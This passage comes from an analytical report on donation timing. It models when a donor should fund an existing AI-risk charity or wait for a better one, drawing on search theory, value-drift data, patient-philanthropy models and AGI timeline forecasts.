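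A donor's equivalent of an exploratory well would be a small gift for a particular piece of work. If she has $10,000 to give, she might offer SI $1,000 towards a paper and see whether it gets written and whether experts think it is good. If the paper is good, she can give the other $9,000 with more confidence, and if nobody writes it, she has lost $1,000. She would learn much less from a general gift of $10,000 to a charity that publishes little about its work.

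She may not need to pay for the test. SI could already cover its costs in 2011, so it was going to write papers whether or not she gave, and she could read them for free. Dependent learning matters more to donors whose gift decides whether the work happens, such as someone considering the first grant to a new group.

### A rule for the simplest case

The rule below is original to this report and applies the method of these works to the donor's choice, with as few assumptions as possible.

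Suppose a dollar given to the new charity would do *m* times as much good as a dollar given to the existing charity today. The donor should work out *m* from what she expects each charity to do with its next dollar, lowering any estimates she doesn't trust. She should also allow for other donors, who may fund the new charity's best opportunities before she does.

Suitable entrants appear at a yearly rate λ (lambda). If λ is 0.1, the chance that one appears in any given year is a little under 10%, and the average wait is ten years. The rate is fixed here, although it may depend partly on what donors do.

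The cost of waiting, *c*, is the net yearly rate at which held money loses its power to do good. It is the combined effect of everything that makes later money less useful, such as the chance that the disaster comes first, minus the return on investments. Held money loses about 2% of its power in a year if *c* is 0.02, about 16% if *c* is 0.17, and about 27% if *c* is 0.32.

Now let *V* be the good that the donor can expect from a dollar if she holds it until an entrant appears. At rate λ, an entrant arrives and she gets *m* instead of *V*, a gain of *m* − *V*. Meanwhile she loses value at the rate *cV*. Since *V* is already the average of everything that might happen, the expected gain and the expected loss must cancel out:

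λ(*m* − *V*) = *cV*

Rearranging this gives the value of waiting:

*V* = *m*λ / (λ + *c*)

This holds as long as λ + *c* is greater than zero. The donor should wait if *V* is greater than 1, which is what she would get from the incumbent today. That happens when

(*m* − 1)λ > *c*

The left side is the extra good an entrant would do, multiplied by the yearly rate at which entrants appear. If *m* is 3 and λ is 0.1, it equals 0.2, so the donor should wait if *c* is below 0.2 and give now if it is above. When *c* is 0.02, a held dollar is worth 2.5 units, so waiting is far better. When *c* is 0.17, it is worth about 1.11, only slightly better than giving now. When *c* is 0.32, it is worth about 0.71, and she should give to the incumbent even though she thinks a charity three times as good will probably exist one day.

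If *c* consists only of the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make the money useless, then λ / (λ + *c*) in the formula is the probability that the entrant arrives before the catastrophe. With λ at 0.1 and *c* at 0.17, that probability is about 37%, and a 37% chance of 3 units is worth 1.11 units.

Using the average wait understates the value of waiting. Held money loses value at a rate of 0.17 a year, so 3 units would shrink to about 0.55 if the entrant took exactly the average time of about ten years. A donor who relied on that figure would give now, but the correct figure is 1.11, because the entrant might arrive next year or in thirty years, and early arrivals are worth far more than late ones. Fisher and Hanemann warned of a similar habit in cost-benefit analysis, where people replace uncertain quantities with their averages even though they could postpone decisions until they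 know more.

The table gives the highest *c* at which waiting is still worthwhile. It shows λ as the chance that an entrant appears within ten years, the form Wei Dai used in his question.

| Chance of an entrant within ten years | λ | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 63% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A donor who thinks the incumbent is nearly as good as any likely replacement should rarely wait, but one who thinks a replacement would be ten times as good can reasonably wait even if the chance of getting it is low. Much of the disagreement about SI was about *m*, because people who thought its work almost worthless would necessarily assign a very large *m* to any competent replacement.

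In the earlier example with points, *m* is 50 if the weak organisation's expected result is +2. If λ is 0.1, waiting is then worthwhile whenever *c* is below 4.9, which is almost always.

A multiple that large depends on the new charity having a capable team and on the donor recognising it when it arrives. Suppose *m* is 3, λ is 0.1 and *c* is 0.17, but she needs two years to become confident that a new charity is as good as it looks. Her money also loses value during those years, which reduces the value of waiting from 1.11 to about 0.79, so she should give to the incumbent. When *c* is 0.02, the same delay reduces the value only from 2.5 to about 2.4. A donor whose money loses value quickly therefore has to judge new charities quickly, which is hard in a field where results take years to appear.

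If *c* is negative, money does more good the longer it is held, so waiting is better even if no entrant ever appears. *The Donor's Dilemma* describes a man named Smith who has $10,000 to give and can earn 5% a year by investing it. Next year he will have more to give, but also the same reason to wait another year. A 5% return alone doesn't make *c* negative, because the return must exceed the combined effect of everything that makes later money less useful. But if *c* stays negative, Smith should never give, whichever charities exist. When λ + *c* is zero or less, the formula for *V* no longer works, because the expected good grows without limit.

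Smith will never do any good unless something changes. For example, the fund may grow so large that extra dollars do much less good than the first ones. The discussion of *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* reworks a model that measured the benefit of income by its logarithm, a common way to account for an extra dollar mattering less to richer people. The original model gave no best date for giving. When the benefit of extra income was made to fall faster, the model gave a best date that depended on how fast incomes and investments grew. This effect matters for a very large foundation or a fund that grows for a century, but hardly matters for $10,000 held for a few years.

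### When new charities differ in quality

The simplest rule assumes that every new charity is equally good. In practice, some would be barely better than SI, some would be worse, and one might be excellent, so the donor has to decide which charity to accept as well as whether to wait. The journalist Kelsey Piper gives the wide variation among charities as a reason for poorly informed donors to consider giving later.

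People looking for work have the same problem. In *Economics of Information and Job Search*, McCall (1970) imagined a worker who gets one job offer per period and pays a fixed cost to search each period. The worker knows what range of wages to expect but not which offer will come next. McCall showed that he should decide the lowest wage he will accept, called the reservation wage, and take the first offer that reaches it. At that wage, the cost of waiting for one more offer equals the improvement he can expect from that offer. If searching becomes more expensive, he should accept less.

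The donor can set a reservation quality in the same way. Call it *q*\*, and let *q* be the quality of an entrant, measured against the incumbent's 1. She should choose *q*\* so that

*c* · *q*\* = λ · E[max(*q* − *q*\*, 0)]

Here E is the average over the entrants that might appear, and max(*q* − *q*\*, 0) is the amount by which an entrant exceeds the donor's standard, or zero if it falls short, since she can refuse it. The left side is what she loses by waiting, and the right side is what she can expect to gain. McCall's worker loses the same sum in each period, but the donor loses a fraction of what she holds, so *q*\* appears on the left side of her equation. If every entrant has quality *m*, the equation gives the same result as the simplest rule.

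The same standard applies to the existing charity. The donor should give to it today if *q*\* is below 1, but if *q*\* is above 1, she should hold her money until a charity with a quality of at least *q*\* appears.

Suppose an entrant is equally likely to have a quality of 0, 2 or 7. The average is still 3, and λ is still 0.1. When *c* is 0.17, *q*\* is about 1.27, so she should wait and accept an entrant of quality 2 or 7. When *c* is 0.02, *q*\* is about 4.4, so she should refuse an entrant of quality 2 and wait for one of quality 7. When *c* is 0.32, *q*\* is about 0.78, so she should give now. The spread in quality raises the break-even value of *c* from 0.2 to about 0.23.

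Variety helps the donor because she can turn down the bad entrants. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved a more general version of this. His searcher faces a set of closed boxes, each with its own cost of opening, delay and range of possible prizes, and can keep only one prize. Weitzman gave each box a reservation price and showed that the searcher should open the boxes with the highest prices first, stopping when she has found a prize better than the reservation price of every box still closed. A box's reservation price rises when its best possible prizes become larger and rarer, but doesn't change when its poor prizes become worse.

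In his example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product. One technology costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other costs 20 and takes twice as long, and it has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. On its own, the first technology is worth 55.5 and the second only 19.7. Yet starting with the second gives the firm a slightly higher expected value, 56.3 instead of 55.9, because the firm can stop if the riskier technology succeeds and still develop the safer one if it fails.

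The donor can treat the incumbent as the safer technology only while she can still fund it. Weitzman's model also leaves out new opportunities that turn up at random, which are what she is waiting for. His equation for the reservation price is still very close to hers because, when opening a box is free but takes time, it also balances the loss from delay against the expected improvement over the cut-off. He noted that the delay term could stand for the chance of a catastrophic accident that ends the search and destroys the prizes, and a donor worried about extinction has to allow for a similar risk.

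Both models assume that the searcher can tell how good an option is before she takes it. The worker knows the wage, and Weitzman's searcher looks inside the box. A donor looking at a new AI risk charity sees a website, some staff and a few papers, which may not show how good it is. If she can't tell a charity of quality 7 from one of quality 0, she can't refuse the bad ones, so the variation in quality is worth nothing to her. The average is then 3 again, and the break-even *c* is 0.2.

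A donor can also set her standard too high. McCall found that a worker who overestimates the wages on offer will search for longer than he expects to, and for longer than he would if he knew the truth. A donor who makes the same mistake may never give at all. Suppose *c* is 0.02 and she expects qualities of 0, 2 and 7, but the real possibilities are 0, 2 and 2, because nobody alive could run a charity of quality 7. She will set her standard at 4.4, refuse every entrant of quality 2, and hold her money forever. If she had known the truth, she would have set her standard at about 1.5 and accepted the first entrant of quality 2.

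McCall's remedy was to have the worker revise his expectations as offers came in, so that a run of poor offers lowers his standard. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) found that reservation prices remain the best guide under a large class of rules for learning during a search. The donor can therefore keep using a minimum standard, as long as she updates it when the evidence changes.

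### When to give up

If λ and *c* are fixed, a donor who starts waiting under the simplest rule never has a reason to stop. When *m* is 3, λ is 0.1 and *c* is 0.17, a held dollar is worth 1.11 units on the first day. If five years pass and no entrant appears, her money can do less than half the good it could at the start, but that loss is the same whether she gives now or keeps waiting. Waiting is still worth 1.11 times the good that the incumbent could do with the money now, so she has as much reason to wait as she did at the start.

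She can go on like this for ever. If λ really is 0.1, there is only a 5% chance that she will still be waiting after 30 years. But if nobody is ever going to start a suitable charity, she will wait until she dies or her money is useless, and nothing in the rule will ever prompt her to reconsider. By holding λ fixed, she has assumed that a decade without a suitable charity is no evidence about how often good charities appear.

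Most people would take an empty decade as a sign that they had been too hopeful. To include this in the calculation, the donor can treat λ as unknown and describe her beliefs about it with a gamma distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about how often something happens. It has two settings, a shape and a rate. With a shape of 1 and a rate of 10 years, her average estimate of λ is 1/10, the same as before, but she allows for the possibility that it is much lower or higher. After *t* years without an entrant, her estimate becomes

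1 / (10 + *t*)

It falls to 1/15 after five years and to 1/20 after ten. She should keep waiting as long as (*m* − 1) times her current estimate is greater than *c*. Since the estimate only falls while nothing appears, once another month of waiting isn't worthwhile, no later month will be either. She should therefore give up after

*t* = (*m* − 1)/*c* − 10 years

If *m* is 3, she should wait 10 years when *c* is 0.1, about 1.8 years when *c* is 0.17, and 90 years when *c* is 0.02. If *c* is 0.2 or more, she shouldn't wait at all. When the wait ends, she gives what she has left to the incumbent, assuming it still exists and still does 1 unit of good per dollar.

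Whether she should wait at all can depend on whether she sets a date to stop waiting. Suppose *c* is 0.17 and she is unsure about λ in this way. If she waits for an entrant however long it takes, a held dollar is worth about 0.92 units, clearly less than she would get by giving today. If she waits for up to 1.8 years and then gives to the incumbent, it is worth about 1.02. That gain over giving today is so small that a modest error in any of the figures would wipe it out.

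The result depends heavily on how confident she is in her estimate of λ. A gamma distribution with a shape of 10 and a rate of 100 years also gives an average estimate of 0.1, but with much more confidence, as if she had already watched the field for a century and seen ten suitable charities appear. A few years without a new one would hardly change her estimate. With *m* at 3 and *c* at 0.17, she should now wait nearly 18 years instead of 1.8, and with *c* at 0.1 she should wait a century. The simplest rule is the extreme case because it treats λ as fixed, so no amount of waiting could change her estimate.

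It is hard to see how anyone could have been that confident about AI-risk charities in 2010, when the field was about ten years old and had produced two organisations, including the incumbent that these donors were unhappy with. The wider distribution fits that situation better, and it gives short waits unless *c* is low.

Sinick's proposal of August 2010 set a condition for ending the wait but no date. A donor who followed him and used the wider distribution, with *m* at 3 and *c* at 0.17, would have stopped waiting in about May 2012, shortly after Karnofsky advised donors to hold their money. She would have missed the improved SI that Sinick described in February 2014. With *c* at 0.1, she would have been prepared to wait until 2020 and could have given to it. Missing the improved SI wouldn't prove that she had chosen the wrong date, since she couldn't have known in 2012 what SI would be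 like two years later.

A donor who plans to wait should first write down the date she will stop waiting and the estimates behind it. News can justify changing the date. She has good reason to wait longer if several able researchers say they are about to start a charity, and less reason if the incumbent improves. But if she extends the date only because it has arrived and she still hopes for something better, she is treating λ as fixed again.

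## What waiting costs when the danger has a deadline

Whether the donor with $10,000 should wait, and for how long, depends heavily on *c*, the yearly rate at which held money loses its power to do good. She can estimate *c* by adding up its parts:

*c* = *h* + *a* + *p* − *r*

Here *h* is the yearly chance that it becomes too late for money to reduce the danger, and *a* is the yearly chance that she never gives the money to the cause. Similarly, *p* is the yearly rise in the price of a fixed amount of good, and *r* is the return on her investments after inflation. Adding them up assumes each one stays steady and doesn't affect the others.

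Michael Dickens put much of the money he earned at a technology start-up into a donor-advised fund, and he has written several essays on when donors should spend such money. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), he tried to estimate most of these parts and called the results "extremely preliminary guesses".

### Donors who never give

A donor who means to give later may lose interest, change her mind about the cause, or die first. Most of the evidence about this comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Dickens cites an analysis of the movement's surveys in which about 60% of members were still taking part after four or five years, a loss of 10% to 13% a year. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* tracks contacts from its author's first year in the movement. About five years later,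 45% of those who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months remained, a loss of about 16% a year, though one person's contacts are a small and unusual sample. Dickens settled on roughly 10% a year.

That may be too high for committed people. In *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, Todd (2020) gathered several unpublished estimates, added a new one for people who attended a weekend retreat in 2014, and concluded that highly engaged members drop out less often than he had thought. One pooled estimate puts the average loss at about 23% over five years, or 5% a year, but the true annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

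Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, has more than a decade of records. The share of members who record donations falls in the years after they pledge, then levels off at about 30%. But some members give without recording it. In the discussion of *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, one member admitted he was behind on his own records, and another participant pointed out that more new members now give through the organisation's website, which records their gifts automatically. Average recorded giving per member has also risen over time, because a small group of very wealthy members give far more than they used to. The share of members who stop recording donations is therefore a poor guide to how much of the pledged money is never given.

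Most of these people had promised money they hadn't yet earned. A donor who has already put her money in a donor-advised fund can still lose interest in AI risk and recommend grants to other causes, or never recommend any, so *a* doesn't fall to zero.

The institution holding the money can fail too. The economist Philip Trammell looked briefly at foundations from the past thousand years that were meant to last and founded with well-defined values. He very tentatively estimated that such foundations lost their money or abandoned their values at a rate of about 0.5% a year. Governments can also seize the money, but Dickens found that only two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, seized everything between 1900 and 2018. After weighting countries by market size, he put the rate at about 0.05% a year.

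### What the money will buy later

The price of doing good can fall as well as rise. GiveWell estimated that its most cost-effective charity in 2012 could save a life, or do something equally valuable, for $2,066 in 2015 money. By 2019 the estimate for its best charity was $443, a fall of about 20% a year, although Dickens warned against taking such estimates literally. Much of the improvement came from one charity, Deworm the World, which had cut its cost per child treated.

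Doing good gets more expensive when other donors fund the best opportunities first. Dickens guessed that learning and disappearing opportunities together could produce anything from a 10% gain to a 10% loss each year, the widest range of any part of his estimate. He thought donors to neglected causes would probably gain by waiting, because people still had so much to learn about those causes, so they should postpone most of their spending.

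In using this argument, the donor choosing between SI and a better charity has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Waiting would show her, among other things, which new charities are good, but she has already counted that benefit in *m* and λ, so she shouldn't also lower *p* because better charities will appear. For her, *p* should cover only changes in what a dollar buys at a charity of a given quality, such as those caused by higher salaries for researchers or less access to the people who make decisions about AI.

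Dickens usually assumes that investments return 5% a year after inflation. Some donors expect much more from shares in AI companies, but 5% is a reasonable figure for a broad portfolio.

### The general case for patience

The economist Robin Hanson argued in the early 2010s that donors should consider saving, because invested money usually grows faster than the economy. Trammell later worked out when this is true and how much a patient donor should spend. He used a model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928.

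Suppose impatience makes people value a benefit 3% less for each year they have to wait for it. Suppose also that their incomes grow by 2% a year, and that this makes an extra dollar worth 2% less to them each year. They will lend money only at 5% interest, which makes up for both. A donor who saves earns the full 5%. She has to allow for the 2%, because a dollar does less for the people she wants to help as they get richer. But she doesn't share their 3% impatience, since she cares as much about people next year as about people now. If her fund also has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, then each year of waiting adds 5% to her money and takes away 2.5% of its power to do good, so *c* is −0.025.

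People who would rather not wait pay her to wait. Her gain is their discount rate of 3% minus her own of 0.5%, so she would gain nothing if hers were also 3%.

For a donor who supplies all the money for a cause, the model also gives the share of her fund to spend each year:

(*rη* − *r* + *δ*) / *η*

Here *δ* is her discount rate, and *η* (eta) measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. When *η* is 1, the share equals *δ*, so a donor with a discount rate of 0.5% spends 0.5% of the fund each year, and the fund grows about 90-fold in a century. If *η* is 2, the share rises to 2.75%, because extra spending would do much less good once the fund is enormous.

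Sjir Hoeijmakers made a similar case in *Investing to Give* (2020), a report for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity. He added that donors who wait benefit from what other people learn in the meantime.

*Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* disputes Trammell's hope that the right legal structure could protect a charitable fund for centuries. Trammell had argued that the many failures of *waqfs*, Islamic charitable endowments, look worse than they are, because a single conquest could destroy all of a region's endowments at once. If the yearly chance of such a conquest were 0.5%, an endowment would have only a 0.7% chance of surviving for a thousand years, but only about a 5% chance of being destroyed in the ten years a donor might wait for a new AI charity.

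Dickens (2020) tried several simple models in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* and found that they didn't strongly favour either choice. Giving later looked better in the simplest one, where no other donors were active and the movement didn't grow. If donations could reduce the risk only temporarily, it was best to spend a share of the money in every period.

A deadline can make it better to give now than to wait. In the example above, the donor gained 2.5% by waiting a year. A 3% yearly chance that it becomes too late to help would cancel that gain, and with a 19% chance she would lose about 16% a year. In 2020, Dickens used 3% as the upper end of his range for AI. That figure came from forecasters on the website Metaculus, who then gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043.

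### Ord's advice on early and late work

Models of AI risk differ in how they include the deadline. The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, discussed it in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His argument has no equations. It is about people's working time, but much of it also applies to money.

Ord's reason for delay is that people see distant threats poorly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may then discover that another kind matters more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. The same effort would achieve more when the danger is near and people know what it looks like.

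Other work is more valuable the earlier it happens. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves years of wasted effort. A researcher who trains early has longer to use her skills. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before, though of these reasons, Ord was least sure how much this one mattered.

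He therefore advised people to spend the next decade mostly on setting priorities, improving their skills and attracting others, and to do more research on specific risks afterwards. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether the risk was real, make the subject respectable to academics and keep supporters interested.

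This advice assumes there is plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median answer gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, while a group of leading AI researchers answered 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A donor who agreed with him in 2014 had a good reason not to buy specific research from a weak charity, since her money would stay flexible while she waited. She had less reason to withhold money from a charity that was good at recruiting people. But if she expected the danger within five years, new recruits would have little time to become useful.

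### Dickens's model of 2021

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) examined whether an earlier deadline means that donors should spend faster. In his model, a single fund decides once per decade how much to spend on AI safety research. If researchers have done enough by the time AGI arrives, everything goes well; otherwise, everybody dies. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough, so Dickens described both with log-normal distributions, in which a value is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it.

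The inputs are the starting capital, the investment return, and the median and spread of both unknowns. The fund tries to maximise its benefit, measured by the logarithm of the money it has left after AGI arrives safely. It gets nothing if humanity dies out, so it has a strong reason to pay for research.

If the median date for AGI is 2050, the fund does best to spend about 3% a year once that date is within a few decades. If the median is a century away, it should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is ten years away, it should spend just 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI still hasn't come.

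These rates are low partly because money left over after AGI has value in the model. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value and asked only how to make extinction least likely. In that version, the fund spent a much larger share of its money each decade, and sometimes all of it at once. The earlier draft suits the donor with $10,000 better because she cares mainly about reducing the danger, and money she still has after AGI may do nothing to reduce it.

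### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to work out when to spend. Cook and Corlouer imagined one funder controlling all the money that effective altruists had set aside for AI risk. The funder can pay for research, which makes people better at building safe AI, or for influence over the companies and governments developing AI, and it invests the rest.

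Each kind of spending has diminishing returns. Doubling yearly spending on research produces only about 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces about 15% more influence. Research slowly becomes outdated, and influence loses half its value in under three years. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 40% less influence in 2022 than in 2015, because more people were competing for it. If so, *p* would be about 7% a year for spending on influence.

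The funder's stocks of research and influence determine how well prepared the world is. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve. Preparation makes little difference at first, then a great deal, then little again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

∫ *Q*(*t*) · *f*(*t*) · e^(−*δt*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and *δ* is a discount rate of 2% a year to account for other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless. The result is the chance of success averaged over every possible arrival date, with later successes counting for less.

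Cook and Corlouer solved this for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. An early deadline calls for faster spending in every row, but the difference is largest when the problem is hard. Money saved may never help if AGI is likely to come soon, but if it is likely to come late, the funder can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, where spending makes much more difference.

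The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he spent "at least five minutes" on each estimate, sometimes no longer. One reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% was far too high a rate for catastrophes unrelated to AI. The funder's wealth was also uncertain. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted across the movement, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication.

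Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random. The best fixed spending rate was then 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than those in the 2030 column, because many of the random cases had later dates or other features that favour saving, but they are still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

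Cook's 2022 follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considers a funder who is nearly certain of a medium-length timeline and then switches to a short one. Changing its spending to match makes the funder's money 40% more valuable by its new estimate. When the switch is from a short timeline to a medium one, the gain is only 20%. On these figures, saving for a distant date when the danger is close is a worse mistake than spending quickly when it is far away.

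### Dickens's model of 2026

By May 2026, Dickens wanted to know how much to give each year from his donor-advised fund, which might hold most of what he would ever give. He returned to the subject in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), where he assumed that money stops mattering at the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give an equal amount every year until then.

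Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. Dickens would spend half the fund evenly over five years and the other half evenly over ten. That means giving 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. If the singularity came after five years, a quarter of the money would still be unspent.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If *f*(*t*) is the probability density of the date, the share of the original fund to give in year *T* is

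∫ *f*(*t*) / *t* d*t*, taken over all dates from *T* onwards

Assuming a median of seven years until a singularity, Dickens found that he should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. He got similar results with two distributions, one of which gave more probability to very late dates. He advised recalculating before each gift, because every year without a singularity changes the forecast.

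The 20% depends on his assumption of equal yearly gifts, which he didn't derive from a calculation of how much good the gifts would do. He reasoned that the effects of early gifts can build up over time, that later gifts benefit from better information, and that a donor who can't tell which matters more is sensible to spread the money. He left out investment returns because 5% a year would have changed little over such a short period.

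None of these models includes a weak charity or a better one that may appear later. In Dickens's 2021 model and in Cook and Corlouer's, the funder can always buy useful research, and in 2026 Dickens assumed he could find suitable places to give. The models' spending rates are therefore a poor guide for a donor who thinks the only available charity would waste her money. She can still use the forecasts behind those rates to estimate *h*.

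### From a forecast to a yearly rate

If the chance of an event is the same every year, its yearly rate is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years until the median date, by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. In October 2026, a median date of mid-2050 is about 23.7 years away, which gives a yearly rate of 2.9%. A median date of mid-2030 is 3.7 years away, which gives about 19%.

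Several current forecasts fall within that range. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord compares his own forecast with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI. The table uses the middle of each forecast's median year.

| Forecaster | What the AI would be able to do | Median | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
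| Kokotajlo | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 19% |
| Patel | Learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does | 2032 | 12% |
| Ord | Take over the world if its goals were wrong, while doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 6% |
| Erdil | Do all remote work | 2045 | 4% |

These forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. An AI that learns an office job easily might still be a long way from being able to take over the world. Ord also notes that the median forecasts are very uncertain. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that the event he is predicting happens by 2027 and a 10% chance that it happens after 2050. Ord's 80% range runs from three years to a century.

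Large surveys usually ask AI researchers to forecast dates assuming that scientific work continues without major disruption. Their answers therefore leave out the chance that a war or strict regulation delays AI. A donor who thinks such a delay is likely should use a later date than the survey's median.

A constant yearly rate also simplifies the forecasts. Kokotajlo puts 28% of the probability of AI arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next one and 13% in the one after that. If AI hasn't arrived by the start of each term, its chance of arriving is about 12% a year until January 2029, 17% a year for the next four years, and 11% a year for the four after that. A donor who uses 19% throughout will be too pessimistic about holding money until the 2030s.

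### When it becomes too late to help

Donations may still help after advanced AI arrives. ScienceMon, a biologist, reasoned in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) that superintelligence would either kill everybody or leave nobody in need of help, so donors to global health should give quickly. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead replace most human workers and leave billions of people poor, which would make savings more valuable. Cook guessed that money would most likely become useless, because he expected either disaster or a world very different from this one. Jackson Wagner expected a transitional period in which AI transforms the economy but ordinary people can still influence what happens.

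Maresca's scenario gives someone who donates to poor people a reason to save, but it gives a much weaker one to a donor who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe. She needs to know whether charities could still reduce the danger after the forecast date. Wagner's transitional period would give charities time to do so, and people would know much more about what needed doing. But governments and companies would be spending heavily on the problem by then, so a small donation might add little. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that her money would still be just as useful after Kokotajlo's date, she should count only about half of the 19%.

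Work takes time, so the last useful moment to start can also come before the forecast date. At a rate of 19%, a research project that takes two years has about a 31% chance of finishing too late. If a new charity would work as fast as the existing one, this delay reduces the value of both by the same share and favours neither. But a new charity may spend two years hiring before it does anything useful, which would make waiting for it worth about 31% less.

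### Adding up the parts

The donor can now estimate *c*. In the table, *p* is 3%, a guess near the middle of a very wide range. For money in a donor-advised fund, the investments return 5% and *a* is Trammell's 0.5%, which is low because it leaves out the chance that she loses interest. In the last row, she keeps the money in her own savings account, where it earns nothing after inflation and she has a 10% chance each year of never giving it. The final column shows the expected good from a held dollar when *m* is 3 and λ is 0.1, compared with 1 for a dollar given to the incumbent today.

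| Median date and where the money is | *h* | *a* | *p* | *r* | *c* | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050, donor-advised fund | 2.9% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 2038, donor-advised fund | 5.9% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| 2030, donor-advised fund | 18.6% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| 2030, savings account | 18.6% | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.7 |

If a donor's median date for AGI is 2038 or later, waiting is clearly better on these figures, and a moderate error in *p* or *a* wouldn't change that. If her median is 2030, waiting is only slightly better, and she should give to the incumbent now if the yearly chance that she loses interest or the fund fails is above about 3.4%. The pooled estimate of how many effective altruists drop out was about 5%. A donor who expects AGI by 2030 should therefore ask herself honestly whether she will still care about the problem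 in a few years.

A donor may not know which forecast to believe. If she thinks the medians of 2030 and 2050 are equally likely to be right, she should average the values of waiting under each, 1.1 and 2.6, which gives about 1.9. Averaging the two rates first gives only about 1.6, because it leaves out how much good the money can do if the danger is far away.

The early date arguably deserves more weight. In a reply to Ord in the discussion of *Broad timelines*, one participant argued that work aimed at an early arrival does more good because fewer people are working on the problem now, the world will have changed less by then, and an early arrival is more dangerous. Suppose a dollar given today does twice as much good if the 2030 median is right as it does if the 2050 median is right. The value of waiting then falls from about 1.9 to 1.6, so this donor should still hold her money, provided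 a charity three times as good is likely to appear about once a decade.

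## How giving or withholding changes which charities exist

Donors can change λ, the yearly rate at which suitable charities appear, because people start charities partly in the expectation that somebody will fund them. The calculations so far leave this out and treat λ as something donors can only estimate. Wei Dai allowed for it in 2012 when he asked Karnofsky how likely it was that a good enough organisation would appear within five or ten years *if* a large fraction of SI's donors moved their money into donor-advised funds.

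He also asked Karnofsky to describe such an organisation and give examples of what it might have achieved, since Karnofsky held charities with broad missions to a higher standard. No answer from Karnofsky appears under either question. New groups started within the ten years, including the Future of Life Institute in 2014, but that doesn't show what would have happened if SI's donors had withheld their money.

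A donor's best choice could depend on what other donors do. Suppose *m* is 3, *c* is 0.1, and the chance of a suitable charity within ten years is 30% if SI's donors keep giving and 50% if they hold their money. At 30%, a held dollar is worth about 0.79 units, less than the 1 unit it would be worth at SI. At 50%, it is worth about 1.23. Each donor therefore does better by doing what the others do. Donors could settle into either pattern and have good reason to stay in it, although they would do more good if they all held.

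Suppose instead that a better charity has a 50% chance of appearing if donors keep giving, because SI trains people who go on to start new charities, and a 30% chance if they withhold their money. Then each donor should do the opposite of what the others do. She can't choose sensibly until she knows whether withholding money makes new charities more or less likely.

### Why withholding might help

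Karnofsky told donors who accepted his criticisms that withholding money was likely to be better for SI's mission than giving it, "through incentive effects alone". He hoped his post would have one of several results, and he thought each would benefit SI's mission. Somebody might persuade him that he was wrong, in which case he would probably try to raise more money for SI. SI might accept the criticisms and become a better organisation within a few years. If it couldn't or wouldn't change, it might lose supporters, whose money could go to other approaches. But losing supporters would benefit the mission only if somebody else was doing something worth funding, which is what Wei Dai was asking about.

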